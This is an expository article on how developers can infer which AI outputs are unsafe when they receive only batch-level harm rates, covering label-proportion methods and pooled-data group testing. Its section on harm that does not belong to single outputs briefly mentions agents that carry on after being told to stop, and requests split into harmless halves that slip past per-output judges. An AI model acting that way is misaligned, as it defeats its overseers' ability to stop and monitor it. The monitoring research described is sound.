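# Learning which AI outputs are unsafe from batch-level harm rates

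## The learning problem and its terms

Developers usually train and correct AI models with feedback on single outputs, in which a person or a program reads one answer and scores it. With batch-level feedback, the model produces a set of answers and someone judges every one, but the developer learns only what share of the set was harmful. If three answers out of two hundred are harmful, the developer sees a rate of 1.5% but not which three they were. The question is whether a model can still learn from such rates which of its outputs are unsafe, and how much more data that takes.

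Since the mid-2000s, machine-learning researchers have tried to infer individual labels from group rates, such as the vote shares by district and disease rates by postcode that governments publish. This problem is called learning from label proportions (LLP). Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) point out in *On Learning from Label Proportions* that a method that recovers individual labels from published rates is also a threat to the people those rates describe.

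### Why only a rate comes back

One reason is privacy. People type sensitive personal and business matters into AI assistants, and providers have grounds not to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its models, adds that the material can distress reviewers and that no human team could read millions of messages a day. The common method of checking an automatic harm detector is for a person to read the conversations it flagged, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) warns that this exposes users' conversations to human reviewers.

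Google can measure how people use Recorder, the transcription app on its Pixel phones, without seeing their transcripts. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), the phones encrypt some users' transcripts and send them to sealed hardware that Google cannot look into. A language model there sorts each transcript by topic, the system adds random noise to the totals, and only the noisy totals come out. Google uses this system to count topics rather than harms, but the same hardware can also run a model that grades the phone's own AI outputs. If that model judged whether each summary was harmful, the developer would learn only the harm rate.

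The other reason is secrecy in audits. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service hands over the test prompts in plain text. The developer may then train on them, perhaps by accident, after which the test partly measures memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the model on secret prompts inside a sealed environment and releases aggregate metrics. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Staff of AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, held the keys and judged the outputs. Google, which could retrain the model, was meant to see the least.

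### Policy, reward and harm label

A *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of response y given prompt x as π(y | x). A *reward* r(x, y) is a number that scores the response, and training shifts the policy towards responses with higher rewards. In the standard recipe, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score single responses, and training uses those scores as rewards. A 2025 textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this training, which works on whole responses, with earlier stages, which adjust the model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Batch feedback applies to a set of responses rather than to each one.

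The *harm label* z of an output is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Where harm is the only concern, 1 − z will do as the reward. A *batch* is a set of k outputs that receives one joint report, and its *harm rate* is the average of the hidden labels:

α = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / k

When the batch size k is 1, the learner gets ordinary feedback, with one label per output. As k grows, it gets fewer numbers for the same amount of text. For example, 10,000 outputs yield 10,000 labels when k = 1 but only 100 rates when k = 100. The *base rate* p is the probability that an output drawn at random from the policy is harmful. A developer wants to reduce p, and each batch rate α is a noisy estimate of it.

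### Credit among outputs, not within one

The *credit assignment* problem is deciding which of many actions deserve praise or blame for a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. For language models, the term nearly always refers to assigning credit within one output or one task. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on that problem. A model may write 30,000 tokens on a hard competition problem and learn only whether its answer was right, and an agent may take a hundred turns, browsing and running code, before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The problem is to work out which token or turn made the difference.

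Assigning credit among separate outputs is a different problem from assigning it among the steps of an episode, although the arithmetic can look identical. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards in each stretch of an episode, and a sum over k steps carries the same information as an average over k outputs. But an early mistake in an episode changes everything after it, so Zhang has to define credit by how the result would have differed had the model done something else at that point. In a batch of answers to unrelated prompts, no answer affects any other, so no such counterfactual is needed. The judge has already marked each output 0 or 1, and the learner's task is to recover what it can of those marks from their average.

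Another related framework is set reinforcement learning, used in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Poly-EPO* (2026), which gives every output in a set the same learning signal. The signal is shared deliberately, because the reward measures a property of the whole set that scores for single outputs could not replace. A harm rate is only an average of single labels, so a learner that had the labels would not need the rate, and sharing it across outputs only loses information.

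### Three goals

Someone who asks whether batch rates can show which outputs are unsafe may want to identify the harmful outputs in a past batch, to recognise harmful outputs in general, or to lower the policy's harm rate. These goals require very different amounts of information.

Identifying the individual unsafe outputs is the most demanding task. Suppose a batch of 100 outputs has a reported harm rate of 5%. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five outputs from 100, and without other information, all of them are consistent with the report. Identifying the right five takes about 26 more bits of information, or the answers to about 26 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A report with only 101 possible values carries less than 7 bits, and the learner has already used those to narrow the possibilities to 75 million.

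Recognising harm in general means fitting a *harm classifier*, a model that estimates the probability that a single output is harmful, including outputs the policy has not yet written. How much information this takes depends on how complicated the pattern of harm is, and a learner can pick up the pattern without identifying which outputs in any particular batch were harmful. Fitting a classifier is still harder than predicting the next batch's harm rate. Yu and colleagues distinguish the two tasks and note that a doctor tracking a disease across a region may only want a forecast of the rate.

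A developer can lower the harm rate without learning which outputs are unsafe. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 outputs from each of two versions of a policy, on the same kind of prompts, and gets back harm rates of 4% and 2%. The gap is about 3.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, so the developer ships the version with the lower rate, though nobody has learnt what was wrong with any answer. In the extreme case, a policy that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero but has learnt nothing about which outputs are unsafe. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence of such learning. Ordinary training gives some protection against this kind of collapse, because other rewards favour useful answers and the standard objective that Liu and colleagues set out penalises drifting far from the original model.

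Success at a harder goal helps with the easier ones. With labels for past outputs, training a harm classifier would be routine, and a good classifier could then score every new output during the policy's training. Getting from an easier goal to a harder one is much more difficult. For example, the developer who shipped the 2% version could not identify the 40 harmful outputs among its 2,000.

### A batch of four

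Take four outputs and a harm rate of 25%. Exactly one is harmful, and a learner who knows nothing else has four equally good suspects. Sending the same report again would not help. Reports on other batches might:

| Batch | The four outputs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bread recipe, medicine dose, sonnet, tax advice | 25% |
| 2 | bread recipe, sonnet, tax advice, train times | 0% |
| 3 | medicine dose, medicine dose, sonnet, train times | 50% |

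Each entry is a new piece of text, so no output appears twice, but the harm rate still rises with the number of answers about medicine doses, from 0% with none to 25% with one and 50% with two. If answers of the same kind are either all harmful or all harmless, the dose answer is the harmful one in batch 1.

Real kinds of answer are not so uniform. Suppose 40% of dose answers are harmful and 1% of all others. Batches with one dose answer then average 10.75% harmful, and batches without one average 1%. A learner can't see this difference in a single report, since a batch of four can only have a rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but can see it across a few hundred reports. Once the learner has worked out the two probabilities, it can use them to reassess batch 1. Given that batch's 25% rate, the chance that the dose answer is the harmful one is now about 96%, up from one in four, so blaming the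 dose answer would still be wrong in about one in 23 such batches.

Learning from these reports requires batches with different mixes of outputs. If every batch held one dose answer, one recipe, one sonnet and one piece of tax advice, the reported harm rates would average 10.75% no matter how many batches there were, and they would give no more reason to blame the dose answers than the sonnets.

### What has to hold

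The example made several unstated assumptions that help the learner. How much a learner can infer from batch harm rates depends on five conditions, and real systems often fail to meet at least one.

1. The learner sees the texts. In LLP as Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, set it up, the learner has every item in full and lacks only the labels. Google's Recorder system keeps back the transcripts as well, and the sealed audit keeps back the prompts. A developer in that position cannot look for what harmful outputs have in common, unless the learning itself takes place inside the sealed hardware. What remains is comparing one version of the policy with another.

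2. The learner knows which outputs were in which batch. A monitoring team might sample 500 of a week's million outputs and publish the harm rate without the list. The developer may hold all million texts, but the rate then describes the week and cannot be tied to any 500 of them.

3. The learner can choose the batches, or at least knows how they came about. Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume random batches, whose members come together without regard to content. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, object that real batches are rarely like that: votes come grouped by region, and advertising records by whatever categories the platform uses. Such structured batches call for different methods. A learner free to choose can do better than either, for instance by placing one suspicious output in several batches and comparing the reports.

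4. Harm belongs to single outputs. Ma and colleagues assume that each label depends on its own item and not on the rest of the batch. Some harm does not work that way. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a kind of coordinated misuse that Tamkin and colleagues call invisible at the level of the single conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds users who probe a model's safeguards again and again, and agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop. For cases like these there may be no correct 0 or 1 to put against each output, and so nothing for the learner to recover.

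5. The reported rate is exact. Google's system adds noise on purpose, and what that costs depends on the size of the batch. An error of one count turns 25% into 0% or 50% in a batch of four, and moves the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point in a batch of 10,000. Judges make mistakes too. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will report a rate of about 2% for a spotless policy. Random noise averages out over many reports, but a grader's consistent bias stays in however many the learner collects.

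## Theory: when batch harm rates reveal which outputs are unsafe

Let η(x) be the true probability that output x is harmful. This pattern of harm is *identifiable* if no other function would produce the same batch reports in the long run. A developer who could read every output and collect batch reports forever would then eventually be able to rule out every harm classifier except the right one. How many reports that takes is a separate question.

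Batch reports cannot show which kinds of output are harmful if every batch has the same mix. In the simplest case, a policy produces harmful outputs of type A and harmless outputs of type B, and every batch holds one of each, so the reported harm rate is always 50%. A classifier that labels every A harmless and every B harmful also predicts 50% for each batch, so it fits the reports perfectly even though all its labels are wrong. Yu and colleagues call learning hopeless whenever all batches are half harmful, because swapping every label leaves a rate of 50% unchanged.

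Random mixing makes it possible to tell whether A or B is unsafe. If A and B are equally common and batches of two form by chance, a quarter of the batches contain two As and have a harm rate of 100%, and another quarter contain two Bs and have a harm rate of 0%.

The learner doesn't need batches that contain only one type of output. Suppose three types appear only in mixed pairs, with long-run harm rates of 25% for A with B, 5% for B with C and 22% for A with C. Doubling each rate gives the sum of two probabilities, so A + B = 50%, B + C = 10% and A + C = 44%. The only solution is 42% for A, 8% for B and 2% for C. Without the A-with-C batches, there would be two equations for three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations of probabilities would fit the averages.

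Many real cases lie between these extremes. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) treats partial identification as the more common situation when only grouped data are available. Searching for the model that makes the data most probable then yields a set of models that fit the data equally well, one of which is the true model.

### The corrected label

With random batches the learner can do much better, and the proof takes only a few lines. Multiply a report by k to get the number of harmful outputs in the batch, kα. Now pick one output x from that batch. It adds 1 to the count with probability η(x). The other k − 1 outputs came from the policy independently of x, so each adds 1 with probability p, the base rate. On average, then,

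E[kα | x] = η(x) + (k − 1)p

where E[… | x] means the average over all batches that contain x. Subtracting (k − 1)p from both sides gives

E[k(α − p) + p | x] = η(x)

The quantity k(α − p) + p is the *corrected label*. The learner can compute it because each report includes k and α, and the average of α over many reports estimates p. For any output, the average corrected label over random batches containing it is that output's true probability of harm, so η is identifiable from random batches of any size.

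Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*. Training a classifier normally means reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. To estimate that loss without individual labels, they compute it twice for each output, once as if the output were harmful and once as if it were harmless. They weight the first by the corrected label and the second by one minus the corrected label, then add the two. The sum is right on average for any model and any loss, so a developer can keep the usual training software and change only the loss function. When they trained an image classifier on batches of 32 handwritten digits, the estimated loss closely followed the true loss but fluctuated more.

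Individual corrected labels can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With batches of 100 and a base rate of 2%, a report of 3% gives every output in the batch a corrected label of 1.02, and a report of 1% gives every output −0.98. The labels are meaningful only when averaged over many batches, and their noise grows with the batch size.

In the earlier example, dose answers have a 40% chance of harm and all other outputs have a 1% chance. If dose answers make up a tenth of all outputs, the base rate is 4.9%. In random batches of four, the reports attached to dose answers average 13.675%, and 4 × (13.675% − 4.9%) + 4.9% = 40%. The reports attached to other answers average 3.925%, and the same formula gives 1%.

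An error in the estimated base rate p shifts every corrected label by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of outputs from most to least suspicious. With k = 100, for example, overestimating p by a tenth of a percentage point lowers every corrected label by about ten percentage points.

Non-random batches are a much bigger problem. If half the batches of 100 come from users whose outputs are harmful 5% of the time and half from users whose outputs are harmful 1% of the time, p is 3%. A harmless sonnet then gets an average corrected label of about 203% if it was written for someone in the first group and about −197% if it was written for someone in the second, because the label depends on the other outputs in the batch.

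### Subtracting one batch from another

Differences between batches, which ruin the corrected label, are the starting point for Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*. They view each batch as a mixture of the same two ingredients. Let P₊ be the distribution of harmful outputs, meaning how often each kind of text occurs among them, and let P₋ be the distribution of harmless ones. Two batches with harm rates γ₁ and γ₂ then have the distributions

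P₁ = γ₁P₊ + (1 − γ₁)P₋

P₂ = γ₂P₊ + (1 − γ₂)P₋

Scott and Zhang call this a *mutual contamination model*, because each batch is a sample of one ingredient contaminated by the other. With two equations and two unknowns, the learner can solve for the harmful ingredient:

P₊ = [(1 − γ₂)P₁ − (1 − γ₁)P₂] / (γ₁ − γ₂)

For harm rates of 2% and 1%, this becomes P₊ = 99P₁ − 98P₂. Suppose dose answers make up 3% of the first batch and 2.6% of the second. Then they make up 99 × 3% − 98 × 2.6% = 42.2% of harmful outputs. The same algebra gives P₋ = 2P₂ − P₁, so dose answers make up 2.2% of harmless outputs. About 28% of the dose answers in the first batch are therefore harmful, which the learner can work out without a label for any individual answer.

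The weights of 99 and −98 make this calculation sensitive to small errors in the two shares. If the learner had measured the first share as 3.1% instead of 3%, the result would have been 52.1% instead of 42.2%. Even with 10,000 outputs in each batch, chance variation in the shares gives the 42.2% a standard error of more than 20 percentage points. Had the harm rates been 20% and 1%, the weights would have been only 5.2 and −4.2, and the standard error less than 2 points. As the two rates approach each other, the weights grow without limit. At equal rates the batches have the same distribution, so subtracting one from the other cannot isolate the unsafe outputs.

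Scott and Zhang therefore pair batches with very different harm rates and weight each pair by the square of the difference, so a pair ten points apart gets a hundred times the weight of a pair one point apart. They evaluate the classifier by its *balanced error*, the average of the share of harmful outputs it misses and the share of harmless outputs it flags. This measure is useful when harm is rare, because a classifier that passes every output has a balanced error of 50%, even if its accuracy is 98%.

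When batches are small, chance can also reverse which of two batches appears more harmful. If two batches of eight outputs have underlying harm rates of 45% and 55%, the batch with the lower underlying rate will have the higher reported rate 26% of the time. Scott and Zhang therefore pair the batches, pool those with the higher reported rate in each pair into one group and the rest into another, and compare the two groups. They prove that this leads to the classifier with the lowest balanced error as the data grow, even if the batches stay small, provided the underlying rates vary from batch to batch.

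Most LLP experiments shuffle the data before dividing it into batches, as Scott and Zhang point out, so every batch has the same expected harm rate. A learner can still get some information from such batches because their actual rates vary by chance. With a base rate of 2%, the typical deviation is 1.4 percentage points in batches of 100. Some batches will therefore have a rate of 3% and others 1%, and a learner can subtract the distribution of outputs in the 1% batches from that in the 3% batches. In batches of 10,000, the typical deviation is only 0.14 points, which leaves almost no signal.

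The method assumes that P₊ and P₋ are the same in every batch, which would rarely hold for batches grouped by topic. Both harmful and harmless outputs differ between medicine and coding, for example. Suppose a medical batch has a harm rate of 2% and a coding batch 1%, and 30% of the medical answers mention milligrams but none of the coding answers do. The formula then implies that 2,970% of harmful outputs mention milligrams. A developer would see that this figure is impossible, but a milder difference between topics would give a wrong figure that looks plausible.

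Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues made the same assumption a decade earlier in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (2009). They described each item by a list of numbers and subtracted the averages of those numbers instead of whole distributions. For a family of models that includes logistic regression, the labels affect the fit only through such averages, so the learner needs no other information about the labels. With two labels, two batches with different rates are enough, and more batches reduce the error.

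One of their examples is a spam folder that contains only spam next to an inbox that is one-tenth spam. The average genuine email is the inbox average minus a tenth of the spam average, all divided by 0.9. Neither average gets a large weight, because the spam folder is pure. A developer with an archive of known harmful outputs would have the same advantage, as long as those outputs resembled the harmful ones in current traffic.

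### Matching the reported rates

*Proportion matching* is simpler than either of these methods and very widely used. The developer trains a harm classifier f so that its average output over each batch is as close as possible to the reported rate.

With random batches and enough data, this works if the model is flexible enough to represent η. Let d(x) = f(x) − η(x) be the classifier's error on output x. To fit the reports as well as η does, f must have errors that sum to zero in every batch. The outputs in a random batch are independent, so the variance of that sum is k times the variance of d. The sum can be zero every time only if d is constant, and then d must be zero.

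In *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for yes-or-no classifiers. If such a classifier makes an odd number of mistakes in a batch, its misses and false alarms cannot be equal in number, so its count of unsafe outputs must differ from the reported count. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of outputs makes an odd number of mistakes in 43% of random batches of 100, so it is unlikely to match the reported counts over many batches. The proof assumes that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect.

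When no candidate is perfect, proportion matching can go wrong even with random batches. Write f̄ for the classifier's average over a batch and z for an output's true label. For random batches, a little algebra gives

k × E[(α − f̄)²] = E[(z − f)²] + (k − 1) × (E[z − f])²

Proportion matching reduces the left side. The first term on the right is the error on single outputs, which the developer cares about. The last term is the squared gap between the true base rate and the one the classifier predicts, and it has a weight of 99 in batches of 100. If no candidate classifier can make both terms small, training will sacrifice accuracy on single outputs to get the overall rate right.

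Li and colleagues show that the resulting classifier can remain worse than the best one in the set by a fixed margin, no matter how much data the learner collects. Subtracting the last term removes the distortion. They prove that a classifier trained with a debiased loss of this kind approaches the best one in the set as data grows, even if that one is imperfect.

Scott and Zhang give a small example of the failure. Each output has a score between 0 and 1, half of all outputs are harmful, and the classifier must flag everything above some cut-off. Harmless outputs are spread evenly over the range, while harmful ones become steadily more common towards the top. The best cut-off is 0.5. In very large batches, however, matching a rate of 50% means flagging half of the outputs, which raises the cut-off to about 0.62. This increases the share of wrong labels only from 37.5% to 38.2%. The scores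 still rank the outputs correctly, and a developer who could check a few labels could move the cut-off back.

Yu and colleagues describe a much worse failure that can happen when batches aren't random. If every batch of 100 contains exactly two harmful outputs, a classifier that misses both and flags two harmless ones still predicts the rate perfectly. They prove that a classifier that matches every rate makes few mistakes when nearly all the outputs in each batch have the same label. For example, if no batch is more than 2% harmful, it must label at least 96% of outputs correctly. This guarantee doesn't help much when harm is rare, because the other 4% can include every harmful output.

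### When content decides the batch

Ma and colleagues allow batches to form in any way, as long as each output's chance of harm depends only on its own text and the labels in a batch are independent given the texts.

This assumption differs from the one behind mutual contamination, and a system can satisfy one without the other. Ma and colleagues' assumption can hold when batches are grouped by topic, provided that advice to take a tenfold overdose is just as harmful in a medical batch as in a batch of recipes. It fails if harm becomes more common one week without changing in kind and some answers are ambiguous, although mutual contamination allows this change. For example, suppose a text is twice as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones. The chance that this text is harmful is about 2% when the harm rate is 1%, but almost 4% when the harm rate is 2%.

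Under their assumption, the number of harmful outputs in a batch behaves like the number of heads from k coins with different biases. Proportion matching uses only the expected count, but the spread of the counts also carries information. For example, if batches with similar content, each made up of four outputs, always contain exactly one harmful output, a classifier that gives every output a 25% chance of harm gets the average right. But if those probabilities were correct, some of the batches would contain no harmful outputs and others would contain two or more. The count is the same every time only if one output is certain to be harmful and the other three are certain to be safe.

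Ma and colleagues use this information by matching several *moments* of the count. The first moment is the harm rate. The second is the share of pairs in which both outputs are harmful, the third is the share of triples in which all three are, and so on. The developer can calculate all of them from the reported rate. In the batches of four, the 25% classifier predicts that both outputs will be harmful in 6.25% of pairs. The reports imply that there are no such pairs, so matching the second moment rules this classifier out.

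Ma and colleagues prove that adding moments never enlarges the set of best-fitting classifiers, and that the set always includes the true one if the model can represent it. In the A-and-B example, matching the first moment requires only that the two probabilities add up to 100%, so 70% and 30% would fit. Matching the second also requires their product to be zero, since no batch ever contains two harms. That leaves "A is harmful" and "B is harmful", which fit any higher moment equally well. In general, matching all k moments reveals the list of probabilities in a batch but not which output each one belongs to. Finding that out requires batches that combine the outputs in other ways.

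This is why the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will approach the true one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open for real structured batches. One of their examples is blood samples, where cells from the same donor may share unrecorded traits. For random batches, the first moment alone already identifies η, so the higher moments can't shrink the set any further. The gains that Ma and colleagues report on random batches in their benchmarks must therefore come from making better use of limited data.

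A developer could also fit the probability of the whole count instead of a few moments. *Learning from Label Proportions with Instance-wise Consistency* (Kobayashi, Mukuta and Harada, 2022) proves that this leads to the same best classifier as individual labels would. But the proof treats the probabilities that the other outputs in the batch are harmful as known, and in training the classifier has to estimate them itself. In the A-and-B example, if the classifier wrongly labels B harmful, each 50% report will train it to label A safe, which reinforces the mistake.

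Ma and colleagues prefer moments because the whole-count calculation becomes impractical with many categories, such as ten labels and batches of 64. With only two labels, harmful and harmless, the calculation takes little compute, so this is a weak reason to prefer moments.

### What more data cannot repair

Some outputs look identical to the learner but differ in harm. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a small child. If the developer records only the answers, and a tenth of the questions that received this answer were about small children, no classifier can do better than assign it a 10% chance of harm. Labeling each answer individually would leave the same limit, so the developer would have to record the questions to remove it.

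Reporting harm by batch creates its own limit when outputs always appear together. Suppose an AI agent writes a plan and a script for every task, and each task forms one batch. If dangerous tasks always produce both an alarming plan and an alarming script, and the report for those tasks is always 50%, the reports can't show whether the plan or the script is harmful. Even a million more such tasks would not help, but a few batches containing only scripts would show which one is.

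All the methods above also assume that harm belongs to single outputs. Suppose someone asks for dangerous instructions in two halves, each harmless alone, and a judge marks both halves as harmful whenever they appear in the same batch. If each half makes up 1% of all outputs and the batches are random, a given half will share a batch with the other half about 9% of the time in batches of 10 and 63% of the time in batches of 100. Its probability of being marked harmful therefore depends on the batch size, so η(x) has no fixed value to learn. A developer can test for this by training one classifier on small batches and another on large ones. If the batches are random and the classifiers still disagree about the same outputs as more data is added, the judge is probably responding to combinations of outputs.

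## Theory: recovering individual labels from overlapping batches

In the methods so far, each output went into one batch, and the learner worked out which kinds of output are unsafe. A developer who keeps a log of past outputs can also put the same output in several batches and compare the reports. If every report gives the exact number of harmful outputs, this can reveal the label of every output, which is the hardest of the three goals. The learner has to know which outputs were in each batch, but it doesn't have to read them or assume anything about what harm looks like.

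The problem began as a puzzle about coins. *On a Combinatory Detection Problem I* (Lindström, 1964) takes it from Shapiro and Söderberg. Counterfeit coins weigh 9 grams, genuine ones weigh 10, and a scale gives the exact weight of any group. The goal is to find all the counterfeits in as few weighings as possible. The weight of a group shows how many counterfeits it contains, just as a batch report shows the number of harmful outputs. Researchers now call this *quantitative group testing* or the *pooled data problem*.

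### Three reports for four outputs

Number four outputs 1 to 4, and ask for the counts in the batches {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Suppose the answers are 2, 1 and 2. Output 4 is in all three batches and each of the others is in two, so the three counts add up to

2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 3z₄

The first term is always even, so the total is odd only if output 4 is harmful. Here the total is 5, so output 4 is harmful. Subtracting output 4 from each count leaves one harmful output in {1, 2}, none in {1, 3} and one in {2, 3}. Outputs 1 and 3 are therefore safe, so output 2 is harmful.

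These batches work for all 16 possible label patterns. Suppose two patterns gave the same three counts, and let d₁ to d₄ be the differences between their labels, each of which must be −1, 0 or 1. Equal counts mean that

d₁ + d₂ + d₄ = 0, d₁ + d₃ + d₄ = 0, d₂ + d₃ + d₄ = 0

Subtracting these equations from one another shows that d₁, d₂ and d₃ all equal a number t, and then d₄ = −2t. Since d₄ can't be 2 or −2, t must be 0, so the two patterns are the same.

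Two batches fixed in advance are not enough to recover the labels of four outputs. If an output is in neither batch, the reported counts don't depend on its label. If every output is in at least one batch, each is in the first only, the second only, or both. With four outputs and three options, at least two outputs must be in the same batches, and swapping their labels would leave both counts unchanged.

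### How few reports can be enough

Lindström extended this to larger logs. For any whole number r ≥ 2, he constructed 2^r − 1 batches that reveal the labels of r × 2^(r−1) outputs. Seven reports are enough for 12 outputs, and 131,071 reports are enough for 1,114,112 outputs, or one report for every 8.5 outputs. He also proved that when the learner fixes all the batches in advance, the smallest number of reports needed to label n outputs is close to 2n/log₂ n for large n.

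The formula comes from counting bits of information. The labels of n outputs can hold up to n bits. A count can range from 0 to n, but for typical labels nearly all counts fall within a few multiples of √n of their average, so each report provides only about ½ log₂ n bits.

Labels hold less information when harm is less common. For n outputs with a fixed share p of harmful ones, Scarlett and Cevher (2017) proved in *Phase Transitions in the Pooled Data Problem* that the threshold is 2H(p)n/log₂ n reports, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one label. As n grows, the chance of any mistake approaches zero with more reports than this and approaches one with fewer. At a base rate of 2%, the labels of a million outputs hold about 141,000 bits, and the count in a random half of them provides about 8.2 bits. The learner therefore needs at least 17,300 reports, or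 one for every 58 outputs.

The number of reports needed falls further when harmful outputs are very rare. Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2019) showed in *Quantitative Group Testing in the Sublinear Regime* that if h of the n outputs are harmful, and h grows as n raised to a power between 0 and 1, the threshold is 2h ln(n/h)/ln h. For 1,000 harmful outputs among a million, the threshold is 2,000 reports.

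### Finding the labels in a reasonable time

These thresholds assume unlimited computing power. The number of ways to choose 1,000 outputs from a million has more than 3,400 digits, so a learner can't check every possible set against the reports.

Carefully designed batches avoid that search. Bshouty (2009), in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, notes that a computer can quickly work out the labels from the counts in Lindström's batches, and gives a simpler construction with the same property. If the learner can see each report before choosing the next batch, it can also use repeated halving. It asks for the count in half of the log, subtracts that from the total to get the count in the other half, drops any half without harmful outputs and splits the rest again. Bshouty reduces the number of reports by splitting many groups at once.

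With random batches, Gebhard and colleagues score each output by adding up the counts of the batches that contain it and subtracting what they would expect by chance. They then label the h outputs with the highest scores harmful. This resembles averaging the corrected label, but here every batch being averaged contains the same output, so the result reveals that output's own label and not just the probability of harm for texts like it.

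The scoring method needs more reports than the threshold by a factor that grows like log n, and for years no fast method for batches fixed in advance did better when harm was rare. *Near optimal efficient decoding from pooled data* (Hahn-Klimroth and Müller, 2021) removed this factor. Its design arranges the outputs in a row of compartments and draws each batch from a few neighbouring ones. Its algorithm labels one compartment at a time and subtracts the harmful outputs already found from later counts. *On a Near-Optimal & Efficient Algorithm for the Sparse Pooled Data Problem* (Hahn-Klimroth, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2023) then cut the number of reports to a quarter by adding small batches that give the number of harmful outputs within each compartment.

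For a million outputs with 1,000 harmful ones, the leading terms of the formulas give these numbers:

| Method | Reports |
|---|---|
| Label every output separately | 1,000,000 |
| Random batches, simple scoring | 63,000 |
| Compartments, 2023 version | 11,700 |
| Repeated halving | at most 11,000 |
| Random batches, unlimited computing | 2,000 |

According to *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (Tan, Pascual Cobo and Venkataramanan, 2024), the best known fast methods for ordinary random batches need a number of reports proportional to n when a fixed share of outputs is harmful. The paper's design, which also uses compartments, needs a number of reports that grows more slowly than n. This design makes the share of wrong labels shrink towards zero, but doesn't guarantee that every label is right.

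### Errors in the counts

In the four-output example, suppose the first count is reported as 1 instead of 2. The counts now add up to 4, so the learner labels output 4 safe and outputs 2 and 3 harmful. These labels fit all the reports, so the learner cannot detect the error. Extra reports can compensate for errors, but the number required depends on how the errors arise.

Scarlett and Cevher add an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) error to each count. They prove that getting every label right takes at least about 4v ln n reports, where v is the variance of the error. If v is proportional to n, which makes a typical error comparable in size to the natural variation between batches, the number of reports needed is at least of order n log n. Smaller errors lower this bound. If v grows only like √n, for example, the bound is twice the number of reports needed when counts are exact.

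One output changes a count by at most 1, which is hard to detect when the errors are much larger. In batches of 500,000, a typical error of 100 counts shifts the harm rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Yet for a million outputs at a base rate of 2%, that error raises the minimum number of reports needed from 17,300 to about 550,000. With a typical error of 200 counts, the minimum is 2.2 million, which is more than the number of outputs.

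Li, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem*, study the case where harm is rare and each output goes into each batch with probability ½. They add an independent Gaussian error of variance v to each count and prove that the required number of reports is of order h ln(n/h)/ln(1 + h/v). Errors therefore add little to the requirement while v is well below h, but once v is far above h, the requirement grows in proportion to v. Reaching this limit takes an exhaustive search. For simple scoring, they guarantee recovery with about three times as many reports at v = h as with exact counts.

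In their other noise model, the *Z-channel*, the reviewer never flags a harmless output but misses a harmful one with a fixed probability, independently each time it appears in a batch. This raises the minimum number of batches from order h to order h log n. Simple scoring already achieves that order, so the misses add little to the number of batches a fast method needs.

When harm is rare, false alarms are much more damaging than missed harmful outputs. *Distributed Reconstruction of Noisy Pooled Data* (Hahn-Klimroth and Kaaser, 2022) models a reviewer who can misread both harmful and harmless outputs, again independently each time they appear. With 1,000 harmful outputs among a million, missing 10% of the harmful outputs raises the number of reports that simple scoring needs from 63,000 to 70,000. Flagging 2% of the harmless outputs raises it to 1.3 million. A batch of 500,000 would then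 contain about 500 harmful outputs and 10,000 false alarms, and the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 from batch to batch.

All these models assume that the reviewer errs independently each time they label an output. If the reviewer instead always gives the same output the same label, even a wrong one, the counts agree with one another, and the learner recovers the reviewer's labels exactly, including the mistakes.

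### Fitting a classifier to batches someone else chose

A developer who can't choose the batches can still look for a harm classifier that matches the reports. But even if a perfect one exists, finding it may take far too long. Saket (2021) proved this for linear classifiers in *Learnability of Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions*. A linear classifier adds up weighted features of an output, such as the words it contains, and flags the output if the total is above a threshold. With individual labels, the standard technique of linear programming quickly finds a linear classifier that fits them all, if one exists.

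With batches of two, a harm rate of 0% or 100% determines both labels, but a rate of 50% tells us only that the labels differ. If 30 separate pairs all have a rate of 50%, more than a billion label patterns fit those rates, and the learner must find one that a linear classifier can produce. Overlapping pairs can make this easy. If additional pairs with a rate of 50% link all 60 outputs into a chain, one label determines all the others, so the learner has only two patterns to try.

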